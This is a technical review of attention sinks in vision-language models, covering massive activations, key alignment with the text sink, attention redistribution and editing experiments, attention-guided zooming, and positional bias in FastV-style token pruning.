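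### The same two dimensions as the start token

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that LLaVA-1.5's visual sinks share massive activations with the start token, the special token that opens every input to the language model. Massive activations are numbers in a token's state that are far larger than the rest. In the 7-billion-parameter version, where each state is a list of 4,096 numbers, the start token and the visual sinks both have them in dimensions 1415 and 2533. Patches relevant to the current word don't have massive activations in those dimensions.

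Kang and colleagues turned this into a detection score for a token with state x:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

Here D is 4,096, and a token counts as a sink if its score is at least 20. At a score of 20, a single number accounts for 20²/4,096, or almost 10%, of the vector's squared length. If all the numbers were equally large, each would account for about 0.02%.

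LLaMA 2 had its massive activations in these dimensions before any training on images. In LLaVA-1.5, they appear in visual sinks at layer 2 and last until the final layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that an early feed-forward layer produces them, as in text models, and that they persist because each later layer only adds to the existing state.

The same image patches act as attention sinks for every word of the question and the answer. The causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to the question, so a patch that has acquired a massive activation keeps it whatever the user asks.

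Kang and colleagues also describe visual sinks as mostly background, but this is less informative than it sounds because most patches are background too. In images from the Pascal VOC dataset, the background contained 90.5% of sinks and 82.9% of all patches. In COCO, it contained 93.7% of sinks and 90.5% of all patches.

To test whether the sinks affect the answer, they blocked text tokens from attending to them and measured the model's accuracy on POPE. Accuracy hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random patches lowered it markedly. They also measured how much each image token adds to the states of text tokens. Sinks added less than other patches despite their high attention weights, as expected if their value vectors are small.

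The drop from random blocking is surprising if it affected only a few patches. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed about 30% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, chosen at random from the informative ones, and the model's score on hallucination tests that included POPE fell by only 0.9 points. Kang and colleagues drew a new random set at every layer, which they acknowledge makes the comparison with sinks less even. The small effect of blocking the sinks is more reliable than the drop from random blocking.

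### Giving the surplus to other patches

If attention to sinks is surplus, it might be more useful elsewhere. Kang and colleagues' method, visual attention redistribution, first selects heads that concentrate on image content. It discards heads that give the image less than 20% of their attention, then keeps those where most of the image's share goes to patches other than sinks. (The required proportion is 50%, 80% or 90%, depending on the type of test.) In the selected heads, it takes 60% of the attention on all sinks and divides it among the ordinary patches in proportion to what they already receive:

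$$a'_{ij} = a_{ij} + \Omega\,\frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{l \in \text{ordinary}} a_{il}}, \qquad \Omega = 0.6 \sum_{l \in \text{sinks}} a_{il}$$

The sinks in this formula include text sinks, which probably supply most of the attention that the method moves. For example, a head that gives 0.40 to ordinary patches, 0.10 to visual sinks, 0.45 to the start token and 0.05 to other text just qualifies at the 80% level. The method moves 0.33 to the ordinary patches, of which 0.27 comes from the start token and only 0.06 from visual sinks. The method also tends to select heads with little attention on visual sinks, so any gains are weak evidence that those sinks were harmful.

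The method needs no training. Scores rose on every test in all six models, including these two:

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 → 63.5 | 64.5 → 64.7 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 → 53.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 → 58.6 | 84.3 → 84.9 |
| MM-Vet | 31.1 → 33.7 | 63.2 → 63.5 |
| POPE accuracy | 84.8 → 85.9 | 87.5 → 88.2 |
| MMVP | 3.3 → 9.3 | 52.1 → 55.6 |
| Captions with a hallucinated object (lower is better) | 45.0 → 43.2 | 30.5 → 30.1 |

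Redistribution doesn't change the model's weights, so variation between training runs can't explain the gains. But Kang and colleagues chose the settings on a tenth of the questions in some of the same benchmarks, which may inflate the results slightly. Two of LLaVA's baselines also look low, because Yuan and colleagues on MMVP and Wu and colleagues on VizWiz reported much higher scores without any redistribution.

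Without the head selection, the model could not produce answers and scored zero on every test in that comparison. Redirecting the attention to text tokens instead lowered POPE accuracy to 70.0%. Many heads evidently depend on their sinks, even though a sink contributes little content.

### Do encoder sinks hold useful information?

Su and colleagues define a sink as a patch that receives high attention but carries little information. Researchers dispute whether the high-norm patches from the encoder fit this definition. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) separates encoder sinks, which already have a high norm in the encoder, from decoder sinks, which look ordinary until they enter the decoder. In LLaVA-1.5, encoder sinks have their largest values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263. Kang and colleagues' score checks only dimensions 1415 and 2533, so their blocking test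 probably provides little evidence about encoder sinks.

While the model generated its answers, each encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention, each decoder sink 1.27% and each ordinary image token 0.15%. The more than 500 ordinary tokens would together receive over 75%, so these figures make sense only as shares of the attention paid to the image. An image typically has three to five encoder sinks, which together receive only about 3 to 6% of that attention.

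Luo and colleagues then trained linear probes on CLIP's output for COCO images. They compared the average of an image's encoder sinks with the average of five random ordinary patches. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Property | Guessing | Ordinary patches | Encoder sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the object | 10.0 | 51.2 | 86.5 |
| Brightness of the scene | 25.0 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| Number of objects | 25.0 | 44.7 | 55.5 |
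| Quadrant containing the object | 25.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 |

Encoder sinks summarize an image's contents well but hold almost no information about where things are. Consistent with this, a model given only the encoder sinks did well on questions about the overall impression of a simple image. Removing the sinks improved accuracy on questions about details in complex images.

When an encoder sink is in the lower half of the image, the causal mask prevents all the patches above it from attending to it in the decoder. One of Luo and colleagues' remedies was to move the encoder sinks to the front of the image tokens, where every other patch can attend to them, and keep their original position embeddings. On a 1,000-question version of MathVista, Molmo-7B-D's score rose from 49.4% to 51.2%. Three other models gained 0.4 or 0.5 points, which is four or five questions. Average scores on four general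 benchmarks rose by 0.02 to 0.42 points.

Moving the sinks to the end, where no other patch can attend to them, lowered InternVL2.5-4B's MathVista score from 62.9% to 60.2%. Phi-3.5-Vision still gained 0.2 points. Luo and colleagues conclude that visibility under the causal mask matters more than RoPE's preference for nearby tokens. The InternVL result supports this, but their description suggests that the moved sinks also received new position numbers, which would have changed distance as well as visibility.

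They also trained models with separate projectors for encoder sinks and other patches, plus a component that sets how much of each to use. The largest gain came with the Phi-2 decoder, where the average on the general benchmarks rose from 48.6 to as much as 54.3. But the Phi-2 baseline scored 51.1 on GQA, well below the 58.0 of a much smaller model in the same comparison, so it may have come from a poor training run. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average rose by at most 0.2 points.

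### Removing both kinds of sink

Fan and colleagues infer nearly the opposite, that encoder sinks are placeholders with almost no information about the particular image. When they averaged each image's encoder sinks and compared the averages across 1,000 images, the cosine similarity was always above 0.99. They also report that the decoder makes little use of these tokens, contrary to Luo and colleagues' measurements.

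They then removed the sinks from LLaVA-1.5's input without retraining it:

| Image tokens removed | General | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Decoder sinks | 58.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 61.3 | 52.7 |
| Encoder sinks | 58.7 | 37.2 | 53.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| Both | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |

Once the decoder sinks were gone, the attention they had received moved to text sinks in the system prompt, which supports the idea that this attention was surplus. Decoder sinks come to resemble the start token after the second feed-forward layer. Skipping that layer for these tokens prevented the resemblance, and the average score was again 52.8.

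Fan and colleagues call roughly another 30% of image tokens "dead". These tokens are also very similar across images, but they receive little attention. Removing them raised the average score to 53.7, almost entirely because scores for locating objects improved.

The high similarity doesn't rule out Luo and colleagues' probe results. Suppose the average sink of an image is a large shared vector c plus a smaller part δ that depends on the image. If the image-specific parts have equal length and are perpendicular to c and to each other, the similarity between two images is

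$$\cos = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lVert \delta\rVert^2}$$

Encoder sinks from different images can have a similarity of 0.99 and still each contain an image-specific part a tenth as long as the part they share. Because these sinks are several times longer than ordinary patch vectors, a tenth of their length is not negligible by comparison. A linear probe can classify images using the image-specific part alone.

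Luo and colleagues found that encoder sinks alone are enough for the model to answer some questions, while Fan and colleagues found that the model can do without them. Both findings can be true if other patches contain the same information.

In that case, the sinks' summary should become more useful when few other patches remain. Li and colleagues in effect tested this when they reduced LLaVA-1.5 to 64 image tokens. Their method, which averages the high-norm patches into a single token, scored 61.6 on MMBench, compared with 60.2 for deleting those patches and 59.9 for leaving them in. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that one summary is useful and that keeping several near-copies of it wastes tokens.

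There is less support for Luo and colleagues' hope that other patches would benefit from attending to the sinks. When Fan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 without any attention updates for image tokens, its score at locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2. Removing the sinks lowered scores by at most 0.2 points on the same tests. Most of what patches gain from each other in the decoder evidently comes from ordinary patches.

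### When sinks help and when they hurt

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, combine the two accounts. They trace encoder sinks to a spike in dimension 650 of CLIP's vectors. The projector mixes all the dimensions and spreads the spike, so an encoder sink enters the decoder with large values throughout. Decoder sinks enter with ordinary values and then develop the sharp peaks at dimensions 1415 and 2533. The last token of the input attended to both kinds of sink much more, per token, than to ordinary patches, which agrees with Luo and colleagues rather than Fan and colleagues.

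Choi and colleagues trained probes at every decoder layer on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple solid shapes. The probes predicted the number of objects, the size of the largest, and the colours and shapes present. Both kinds of sink gave better results than a sample of five ordinary patches on all four tasks, most clearly on counting. For colour and shape, the gap gradually closed in deeper layers. Even decoder sinks, which resemble the start token, therefore contain information about the scene.

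A probe can't establish that the model uses this information, so they also changed how much attention each group received. They multiplied the keys of one group by a factor s in one layer at a time:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{s_j\, q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Sinks helped on tasks that depend on the whole scene but hurt performance on tasks that need local detail. The best balance also varied between layers. Choi and colleagues then trained a small module to choose the factors for each input, keeping the rest of the model frozen. The module improved results on representative benchmarks when they applied it to most of the layers.

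Multiplying a group of tokens' attention scores by a factor above one raises the positive scores but makes the negative ones more negative, so it can reduce the attention that some of those tokens receive. This doesn't undermine the finding that the balance matters, but the factors are not a simple measure of how much attention the sinks should get.

### Where in the decoder attention follows the question

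The image tokens stay the same whatever the question, but each question's tokens produce different queries. In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) gave a model three prompts about the same picture of a café. In the decoder's early and final layers, attention fell on nearly the same patches each time. In the middle layers, it moved to the menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and to the clock for a question about the time.

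This was measured by taking the 5% of image tokens with the most attention in each layer and calculating how much these sets overlapped between prompts. This definition is looser than that of a massive activation. It selects about 29 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches, so some of them may show prominent objects relevant to several prompts.

Song and Yoo then steered attention towards patches that a separate vision model had marked as relevant. They added 5 to the attention scores of marked patches and subtracted 2 from the others. Since softmax takes exponentials, this multiplies the weight of a marked patch relative to an unmarked one by

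$$e^{5+2} \approx 1{,}100$$

Most of the reported gains were measured at the best layer for each benchmark, so they are upper limits. A fairer test fixed the intervention at layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where attention varied most with the prompt. TextVQA rose from 44.0 to 54.6 and GQA from 57.1 to 62.3, while scores on the other tests changed little. Marking random patches instead gave 43.1 on TextVQA and 57.0 on GQA, so the gains depended on choosing the right patches.

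Song and Yoo's baselines are low, however. Kang and colleagues measured 62.0 on GQA for the same model without any intervention, almost exactly what Song and Yoo reached with steering. The steering may have partly made up for a weakness in their test setup.

When Song and Yoo steered three layers at once, the average TextVQA score was 62.1 for sets of middle layers and 2.4 for sets of very early ones. Together with the failure of Kang and colleagues' method when applied to all heads, this suggests that overriding attention to sinks is risky even when the sinks' content isn't needed. It doesn't prove that the sinks in early layers are useful, because the steering also shifts attention between text and image.

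### What the causal mask contributes

The mask can't determine which patches become visual sinks for the question, because it leaves every patch equally visible to the question's tokens. The start token already has the advantages that the mask gives the first position in the sequence.

The selection of sink patches seems to begin before the decoder. Fan and colleagues found that the vectors of patches that later become sinks are already similar across images at the decoder's input, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, before the mask has any effect. The encoder and projector apparently produce a recognizable type of patch vector, which the decoder's early layers then turn into something like the start token. Li and colleagues' results also suggest an origin before the decoder, since filtering patches at that stage cut the proportion of sink tokens inside the decoder by about 73%. But their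 filter also discards many ordinary patches, so the reduction can't be attributed to removing high-norm patches alone.

The vision encoder alone doesn't explain visual sinks either. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder, but *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that sinks take 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The causal mask can't account for the difference because both models' decoders use one. The main change between the models is the language model, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

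The mask most clearly contributes by keeping visual sinks independent of the question. Under a prefix-LM mask, image tokens could attend to the question, so different patches could become sinks for different questions. The mask may also contribute indirectly, because during the language model's training on text it helps make the start token a sink, which sets up the mechanism that some patches later trigger. Lifting the mask between patches afterwards wouldn't undo that training. Counting visual sinks in Wu and colleagues' matched causal and bidirectional models would show how much the mask adds during training on images, but none of these studies made that comparison.

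## What makes a patch a sink: a test on ten models

Most of the earlier evidence about visual sinks comes from LLaVA-1.5, where they have unusually large values in a few dimensions of the token's state. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026), Zhang, Martin and colleagues looked for a feature that identifies visual sinks across ten models from four families. They concluded that a visual sink is an image token whose key points in the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention from the question.

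### A hundred times the uniform share

The definition starts from a_j, the attention that image token j receives in one layer, averaged over all heads and all question tokens. Dividing by the total for the image gives the token's share of the in-image attention:

$$r_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{j' \in \text{image}} a_{j'}}$$

If all n image tokens received equal attention, each token's share would be 1/n. A token counts as a visual sink if its share is at least 100/n and it lies outside the target box, the rectangle around the object that the question is about.

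The second condition requires images with known targets. *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) includes a benchmark of 191 photographs, averaging 2,246 × 1,582 pixels, with questions about small details. Of the questions, 115 are about an attribute such as colour and 76 are about the relative position of two objects. The target boxes cover 0.3 to 0.4% of the image tokens, so a patch chosen at random almost never falls inside one.

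The threshold is stricter for images with fewer tokens. Qwen3-VL turns a V* photograph into about 3,300 image tokens, so a patch must receive 3% of the in-image attention to count as a sink. In LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576 tokens, it would have to receive 17%. The decoder sinks that Luo and colleagues measured in LLaVA-1.5 averaged 1.27%, which is about seven times the uniform share but below this threshold.

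### Which models have sinks

The table shows each model's peak layer, where sinks hold the largest share of in-image attention, excluding the first quarter of the layers. Four of the ten models would otherwise peak in that first quarter.

| Model | Language model | Sinks per image | Attention per sink, times uniform | Share of in-image attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 1,259 | 66% |
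| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 1,049 | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 163 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 342 | 24% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 151 | 8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 93 | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 2,093 | 76% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 | 4.4 | 205 | 63% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 | 2.7 | 444 | 66% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 | 2.6 | 488 | 81% |

Zhang, Martin and colleagues call a model sink-bearing if the share exceeds 15%, as it does in seven of the ten models. They argue that the language model largely determines whether a model is sink-bearing. Their main evidence is the contrast between InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share a vision encoder.

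That comparison is imperfect. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *InternVL3.5* that pre-training updates all of the model's parameters together, so models that share an encoder start with the same encoder weights but don't keep them. They also changed the training data and added reinforcement learning. Using Qwen3 doesn't guarantee strong sinks either, since both 2-billion-parameter models use it and fall below 15%. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder, so it is simpler evidence that sinks can form without one.

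The sinks depend little on the question. The sets of sinks found with the V* question and with a generic prompt overlapped by 73 to 92% (tokens in both sets as a share of tokens in either).

### Keys that point the same way

In the models with ordinary full attention, the text sink receives 49 to 77% of the question's attention. This sink is the first token in the Qwen3 and Mistral models and a newline in the system prompt in InternVL3-8B. Its key is the same for every image and question because of the causal mask.

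To compare an image token's key k_j with the text sink's key k_t, the researchers subtract the average image key k̄ from both and take the cosine of the angle between the results:

$$\tilde c_j = \frac{\langle k_j - \bar k,\; k_t - \bar k\rangle}{\lVert k_j - \bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_t - \bar k\rVert}$$

They compute this for every key head in a layer and average the results. Centring, or subtracting the mean, matters because all the image keys in a model may point partly towards or away from the text sink. The centred cosine measures how far a patch stands out from the other patches in that direction. In the four sink-bearing models with full attention, the median for sinks was between 0.95 and 1.00, while ordinary patches and the target stayed near 0.

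They compared six possible detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen other image token. An AUC of 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The figures cover the seven sink-bearing models:

| Detector | Mean AUC (%) | Lowest AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large hidden state | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Small value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Small key vector | 77.4 | 49.0 |
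| Little variation in score between question tokens | 78.4 | 65.0 |
| Cosine with the text sink's key | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Centred cosine | 99.9 | 99.0 |

Only the centred cosine reached an AUC of 99% in every model, but its advantage comes entirely from Gemma 4. In the other four sink-bearing models, a small value vector identified the sinks about equally well. A high AUC is also easier to reach than it sounds when sinks are rare. Among 3,300 tokens, a sink can rank below 30 ordinary ones and still contribute an AUC of 99%. A stricter test is to take the k highest-scoring tokens in an image with k sinks and count how many are sinks. For the centred cosine, the share was at least 95% in the four full-attention models, but 61%, 18% and 7% in the three Gemma models. The two smaller Gemma models also reuse keys from much earlier layers, so their scores compare the attention of one layer with the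 keys of another.

In the Qwen3 models, key alignment and massive activations are probably two descriptions of the same thing. A layer rescales each token's state to a standard length and multiplies it by a matrix to get the key. If the same few huge numbers dominate the states of a patch and the start token, the rescaled states are nearly equal, and so are the keys. This doesn't explain why only some patches acquire those numbers.

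### Removing a sink and creating one

A detector shows only that alignment and attention go together. To test whether alignment causes the attention, the researchers edited keys in the peak layers of the four full-attention models. If û is the text sink's key scaled to length one, they removed that direction from an aligned image key by

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \langle k_j, \hat u\rangle\,\hat u$$

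As a control, they removed a random direction instead. In a second test, they replaced the keys of eight random image tokens with the text sink's key, or with a random key of the same length. The table gives shares of in-image attention in percent:

| Model | Aligned tokens, before | Direction removed | Random direction removed | Eight tokens with the text sink's key | Eight tokens with a random key |
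|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68 | 0 | 66 | 97 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 0 | 74 | 95 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 0 | 35 | 96 | 9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49 | 25 | 49 | 91 | 64 |

In Pixtral, the sink's share only halved. The model's image keys generally point away from the text sink, so a key with a zero component in that direction still stands out. Setting the sink's component to the median of the image keys instead of to zero reduced its share to 0, and the random-key control, adjusted the same way, fell from 64% to 1%.

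These tests used only 20 images, but the effects are far too large to be sampling noise. The second test's result was almost guaranteed, because a query gives identical keys identical scores, so each altered token must receive as much attention as the text sink. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink receives about 74% of the attention. Before softmax normalization, eight copies of it weigh 8 × 0.74 = 5.92 and everything else weighs at most 0.26, so the copies should receive about 96% of the in-image attention. The removal test is more informative because the rest of the key could have kept attracting attention but didn't.

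Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, found that the key plays the same role in four other models. They blocked attention to the original text sink and copied its key to another token of the prompt template. On questions from MMStar, that token's share of attention rose from 0.06% to 42% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 0.1% to 76% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It rose less in Gemma-3-4B (0.5% to 15%) and Qwen2.5-VL-3B (0.03% to 3%). Copying only the sink's value vector had almost no effect on attention.

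Copying only the key also cost Qwen2.5-VL-7B 35 points of accuracy on MMStar, while copying both key and value left accuracy about where it had been. A token can apparently absorb this much attention harmlessly only if it has little to pass on. (The two conditions also differed in how much attention the token received, so they don't isolate the value vector.)

### Borrowed and not seen

For the main experiment, Zhang, Martin and colleagues edited keys at every layer, using all the V* questions. They selected image tokens with a centred cosine above 0.5 and moved each one's component along û to the median:

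$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(\langle k_j, \hat u\rangle - \mathrm{median}_{j'}\langle k_{j'}, \hat u\rangle\big)\,\hat u$$

If more than 2% of a layer's image tokens passed the threshold, they left that layer alone. The queries and values stayed as they were. Each cell gives the figure before and after the edit, in percent:

| Model | Attention on the text sink | Most-attended patch in the target box | Accuracy | Answers unchanged |
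|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67 | 0 → 47 | 73 → 73 | 99 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68 | 0 → 41 | 73 → 73 | 98 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65 | 0 → 72 | 71 → 68 | 94 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51 | 0 → 16 | 50 → 50 | 97 |

The freed attention goes mostly to the text sink, which is why the paper calls it "borrowed". Softmax would produce much of this effect anyway, because when one token loses weight, the others gain in proportion to what they already have, and the text sink has the most. But softmax doesn't explain why attention to the target stayed the same. The reason seems to be that the heads that attend most to sinks attend little to the target, so freeing their attention does little for it. Heads that gave 80% of their in-image attention to sinks gave the target about a tenth of its uniform share, while heads that gave sinks less than half gave the target 10 to 30 times its uniform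 share.

"Not seen" refers to what the sinks add to the model's states. At the peak layers of these four models, sinks held 29 to 77% of the in-image attention but supplied only 3 to 16% of the attention output, measured by length. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical patch's and pointed in roughly the same direction as the text sink's. Luo and colleagues and Choi and colleagues found that sinks hold information about the scene. The results need not conflict, because those studies trained probes on the tokens' states in other models, and a state can hold information that the value vector doesn't pass on.

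The researchers also tried Kang and colleagues' remedy, which moves attention from the sinks to other patches. Attention to the target rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat in both. The gains reported in the earlier study, if real, don't carry over to these models.

The edit reduced accuracy in some tests. Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 68% to 61% on V* and by 13 to 14 points on HR-Bench, another test of fine detail in large images, while InternVL3.5-2B lost 3 points on V*. In an early layer of Qwen3-VL-2B, moving weakly aligned tokens to the median created a new sink with nearly 1,000 times the uniform share of attention. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers brought accuracy back to 65%, compared with 66% in a second run of the unedited model.

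Visual sinks may contribute almost nothing to an answer, but the text sink's direction, which creates them, also helps determine how much attention ordinary tokens receive, including every other patch. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues shrank the component along this direction in all visible keys, in heads that were attending to the image or the question. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 2.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and less than a point in two other models. On five of the benchmarks, LLaVA-OneVision gained 2.4 points from shrinking only the text sink's own key, compared with 3.9 for all keys.

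### Using the map to choose where to zoom

The edit changes the attention map much more than it changes the answers. In the four models, the most-attended patch was never in the target box before the edit, but was in the box in 16 to 72% of images afterwards. The target moved to the top without gaining attention, because the sinks no longer outranked it.

The zero is partly due to which layers were averaged. Sinks in the Qwen3 models appear at about half depth. At Qwen3-VL-8B's best layer, the most-attended patch in the unedited map was in the box in 80% of images. Deleting every token above 100 times the uniform share from the map works less well than the key edit, because other aligned tokens with 10 to 100 times the uniform share then rank highest. In the later layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, the top patch was in the box in 20% of images after deletion and 45% after the key edit.

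To test whether a cleaned map is useful, Zhang, Martin and colleagues let models zoom in while reasoning. When a model first becomes uncertain about its next word (an entropy above 1 nat, after at least 32 tokens of reasoning), the program finds the window with the most attention, which is a third as wide and a third as tall as the image. It crops that window from the original photograph and inserts it into the reasoning as a second image. The map comes from a separate pass through two middle layers, so the model that writes the answer is unedited.

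They ran this on V*, two versions of HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader set of questions about high-resolution images. Accuracy rose in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 points on average. For seven models they also chose the window from the raw map:

| Model | V* crops containing a target, raw → cleaned | Average gain, raw map | Average gain, cleaned map |
|---|---|---|---|
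| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22% → 90% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8% → 89% | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 13% → 38% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80% → 88% | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 81% → 81% | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 91% → 91% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 82% → 76% | 3.1 | 2.4 |

This window covers about a ninth of the image, so Qwen3-VL-4B's raw map did no better than chance. Cleaning helped most in the three models with the strongest sinks and made little difference in the others, as we would expect if sinks were the problem.

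Zooming itself, however, accounts for most of the benefit. Over these seven models, the average gain was 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned one. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 1.5 points from raw crops even though 78% of them missed the target on V*, so part of the gain may come from the interruption or from seeing more of the image in detail. The experiment had no control that zoomed in on a random window or at a random moment, and six of the ten models zoomed in on more than 90% of questions in every benchmark.

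### Gemma 4 and the sliding window

Gemma 4's sinks arise from a limit on which tokens the question can attend to. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google, 2026) describes a decoder in which five of every six layers (four of every five in E2B) use sliding-window attention, where a token can attend only to a limited stretch of the tokens before it. The model card, *Gemma 4 31B* (Google DeepMind), gives the window's length as 512 tokens in E2B and E4B and 1,024 in the 12-billion-parameter model. A V* photograph takes up about 1,080 tokens, so in these layers the question, which comes after the photograph, can't attend to the text sink before it.

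The sinks appear in exactly these layers. In the few layers with full attention, no image token takes a large share. Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested whether image tokens were standing in for the text by shrinking the photograph to 261 tokens, so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The table gives percentages for the sliding-window layers, before and after:

| Model | Question's attention on text before the image | On the image | On the strongest image token | That token's share of in-image attention |
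|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0 → 38 | 55 → 19 | 21 → 7 | 37 → 35 |
| E4B | 0 → 37 | 51 → 16 | 16 → 3 | 30 → 18 |
| 12B | 0 → 49 | 60 → 14 | 10 → 3 | 17 → 19 |

Much of the attention on the image moved to the text once the question could reach that text, so what the mask leaves visible affects how much attention image tokens receive. But the text sink took little of it, and in two of the three models the strongest image token kept the same share of the attention the image still received. The window therefore explains why the image receives so much attention better than why that attention concentrates on a few patches. Shrinking the photograph also blurred it, which may have had its own effects.

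In Gemma 4, unlike the other models, the sinks contribute substantially to the attention output. Their value vectors are of ordinary size, and at the peak layer their contribution is 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the whole output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. Removing it changed the output's direction substantially, with a cosine to the original of 0.67 in the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.41 in E4B and 0.02 in E2B. The key edit is a poorer test here. It noticeably changed the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions on V*, but the strongest image token's share of in-image attention fell only from 15% to 13%, so the change can't be attributed to losing the sinks.

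## Attention maps that favour the bottom of the image

Position distorts an attention map across the whole image, and more gradually than sinks, which affect a few scattered patches. In LLaVA-type models, attention from text tokens tends to rise from the top rows to the bottom ones whatever the image shows, so anyone who reads the map as a record of what the model used will overestimate how much it used the lower part of most photographs.

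Token pruning shows this at scale, because many pruning methods discard the image tokens that receive the least attention. The tokens kept across thousands of images show which parts of the image tend to receive the most attention, and the pruned model's accuracy shows whether those parts mattered.

### Keeping the most-attended tokens

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced FastV, the baseline for most later work, in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*. They measured attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 images with prompts. Image tokens made up 64% of the input, but after the second layer an average image token received only 0.21% as much attention as an average system prompt token. FastV therefore runs the first few layers as usual, ranks the image tokens by attention and discards the lowest-ranked ones for the remaining layers. Discarding half the image tokens after layer 2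 reduced computation in LLaVA-1.5-13B by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked at which tokens survive. On 8,910 samples from POPE, tokens near the end of the image received much more attention, and FastV kept them far more often than the rest. They then compared FastV with simpler ways of choosing tokens. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5-7B's full score that remained, averaged over eight tests:

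| Choice of tokens | 144 tokens kept | 64 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Averages of neighbouring tokens | 96.4 | 87.6 |
| FastV | 89.8 | 78.2 |
| FastV within windows | 93.2 | 87.2 |
| Lowest attention instead of highest | 70.8 | 61.8 |

Random selection beat FastV on seven of the eight tests with 144 tokens kept and on all eight with 64. The windowed version of FastV keeps a fixed number of tokens from each stretch of the sequence, which covers the image more evenly, and it recovered much of the loss. Wen and colleagues conclude that uneven coverage was a key cause of FastV's poor results.

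But the windowed version still scored lower on average than random selection, although both spread their tokens over the whole image. Within a window, attention at this depth was apparently no better than chance at finding useful tokens. The version that kept low-attention tokens did poorly, which suggests that attention carries some signal. However, that version probably also kept mostly the top of the image, and this could explain part of its poor result.

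Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, measured the bias toward the bottom of the image in a model with a SigLIP encoder and a Llama 2 decoder. When FastV kept a quarter of the image tokens after layer 3, their average position was 80.7% of the way down the image. Keeping tokens evenly across the image would give 50%, and keeping only the bottom quarter would give 87.5%. The bias was weaker when they pruned after layer 8, 16 or 24, and the kept tokens also began to cluster around the relevant object.

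Pruning after layer 3 reduced scores for locating objects by 86 to 91%, but scores on seven other tests fell by less than 8%. A model can evidently do well on popular benchmarks without most of the upper half of each image.

### Distance, padding and the ranking

Endo and colleagues attribute this bias to RoPE, because the last text token is farther from the top patches than from the bottom ones. To test this, they left RoPE out when ranking patches for pruning but kept it in the model itself. The average score for locating objects rose from 5.9 to 16.7 when they pruned after layer 3, and from 23.3 to 27.3 after layer 8. They got higher scores at both depths, 28.0 and 30.3, by keeping patches on a regular grid and ignoring attention. Combining the grid with the RoPE-free ranking gave 35.6 after layer 8, so by that depth attention adds something that a regular grid alone does not.

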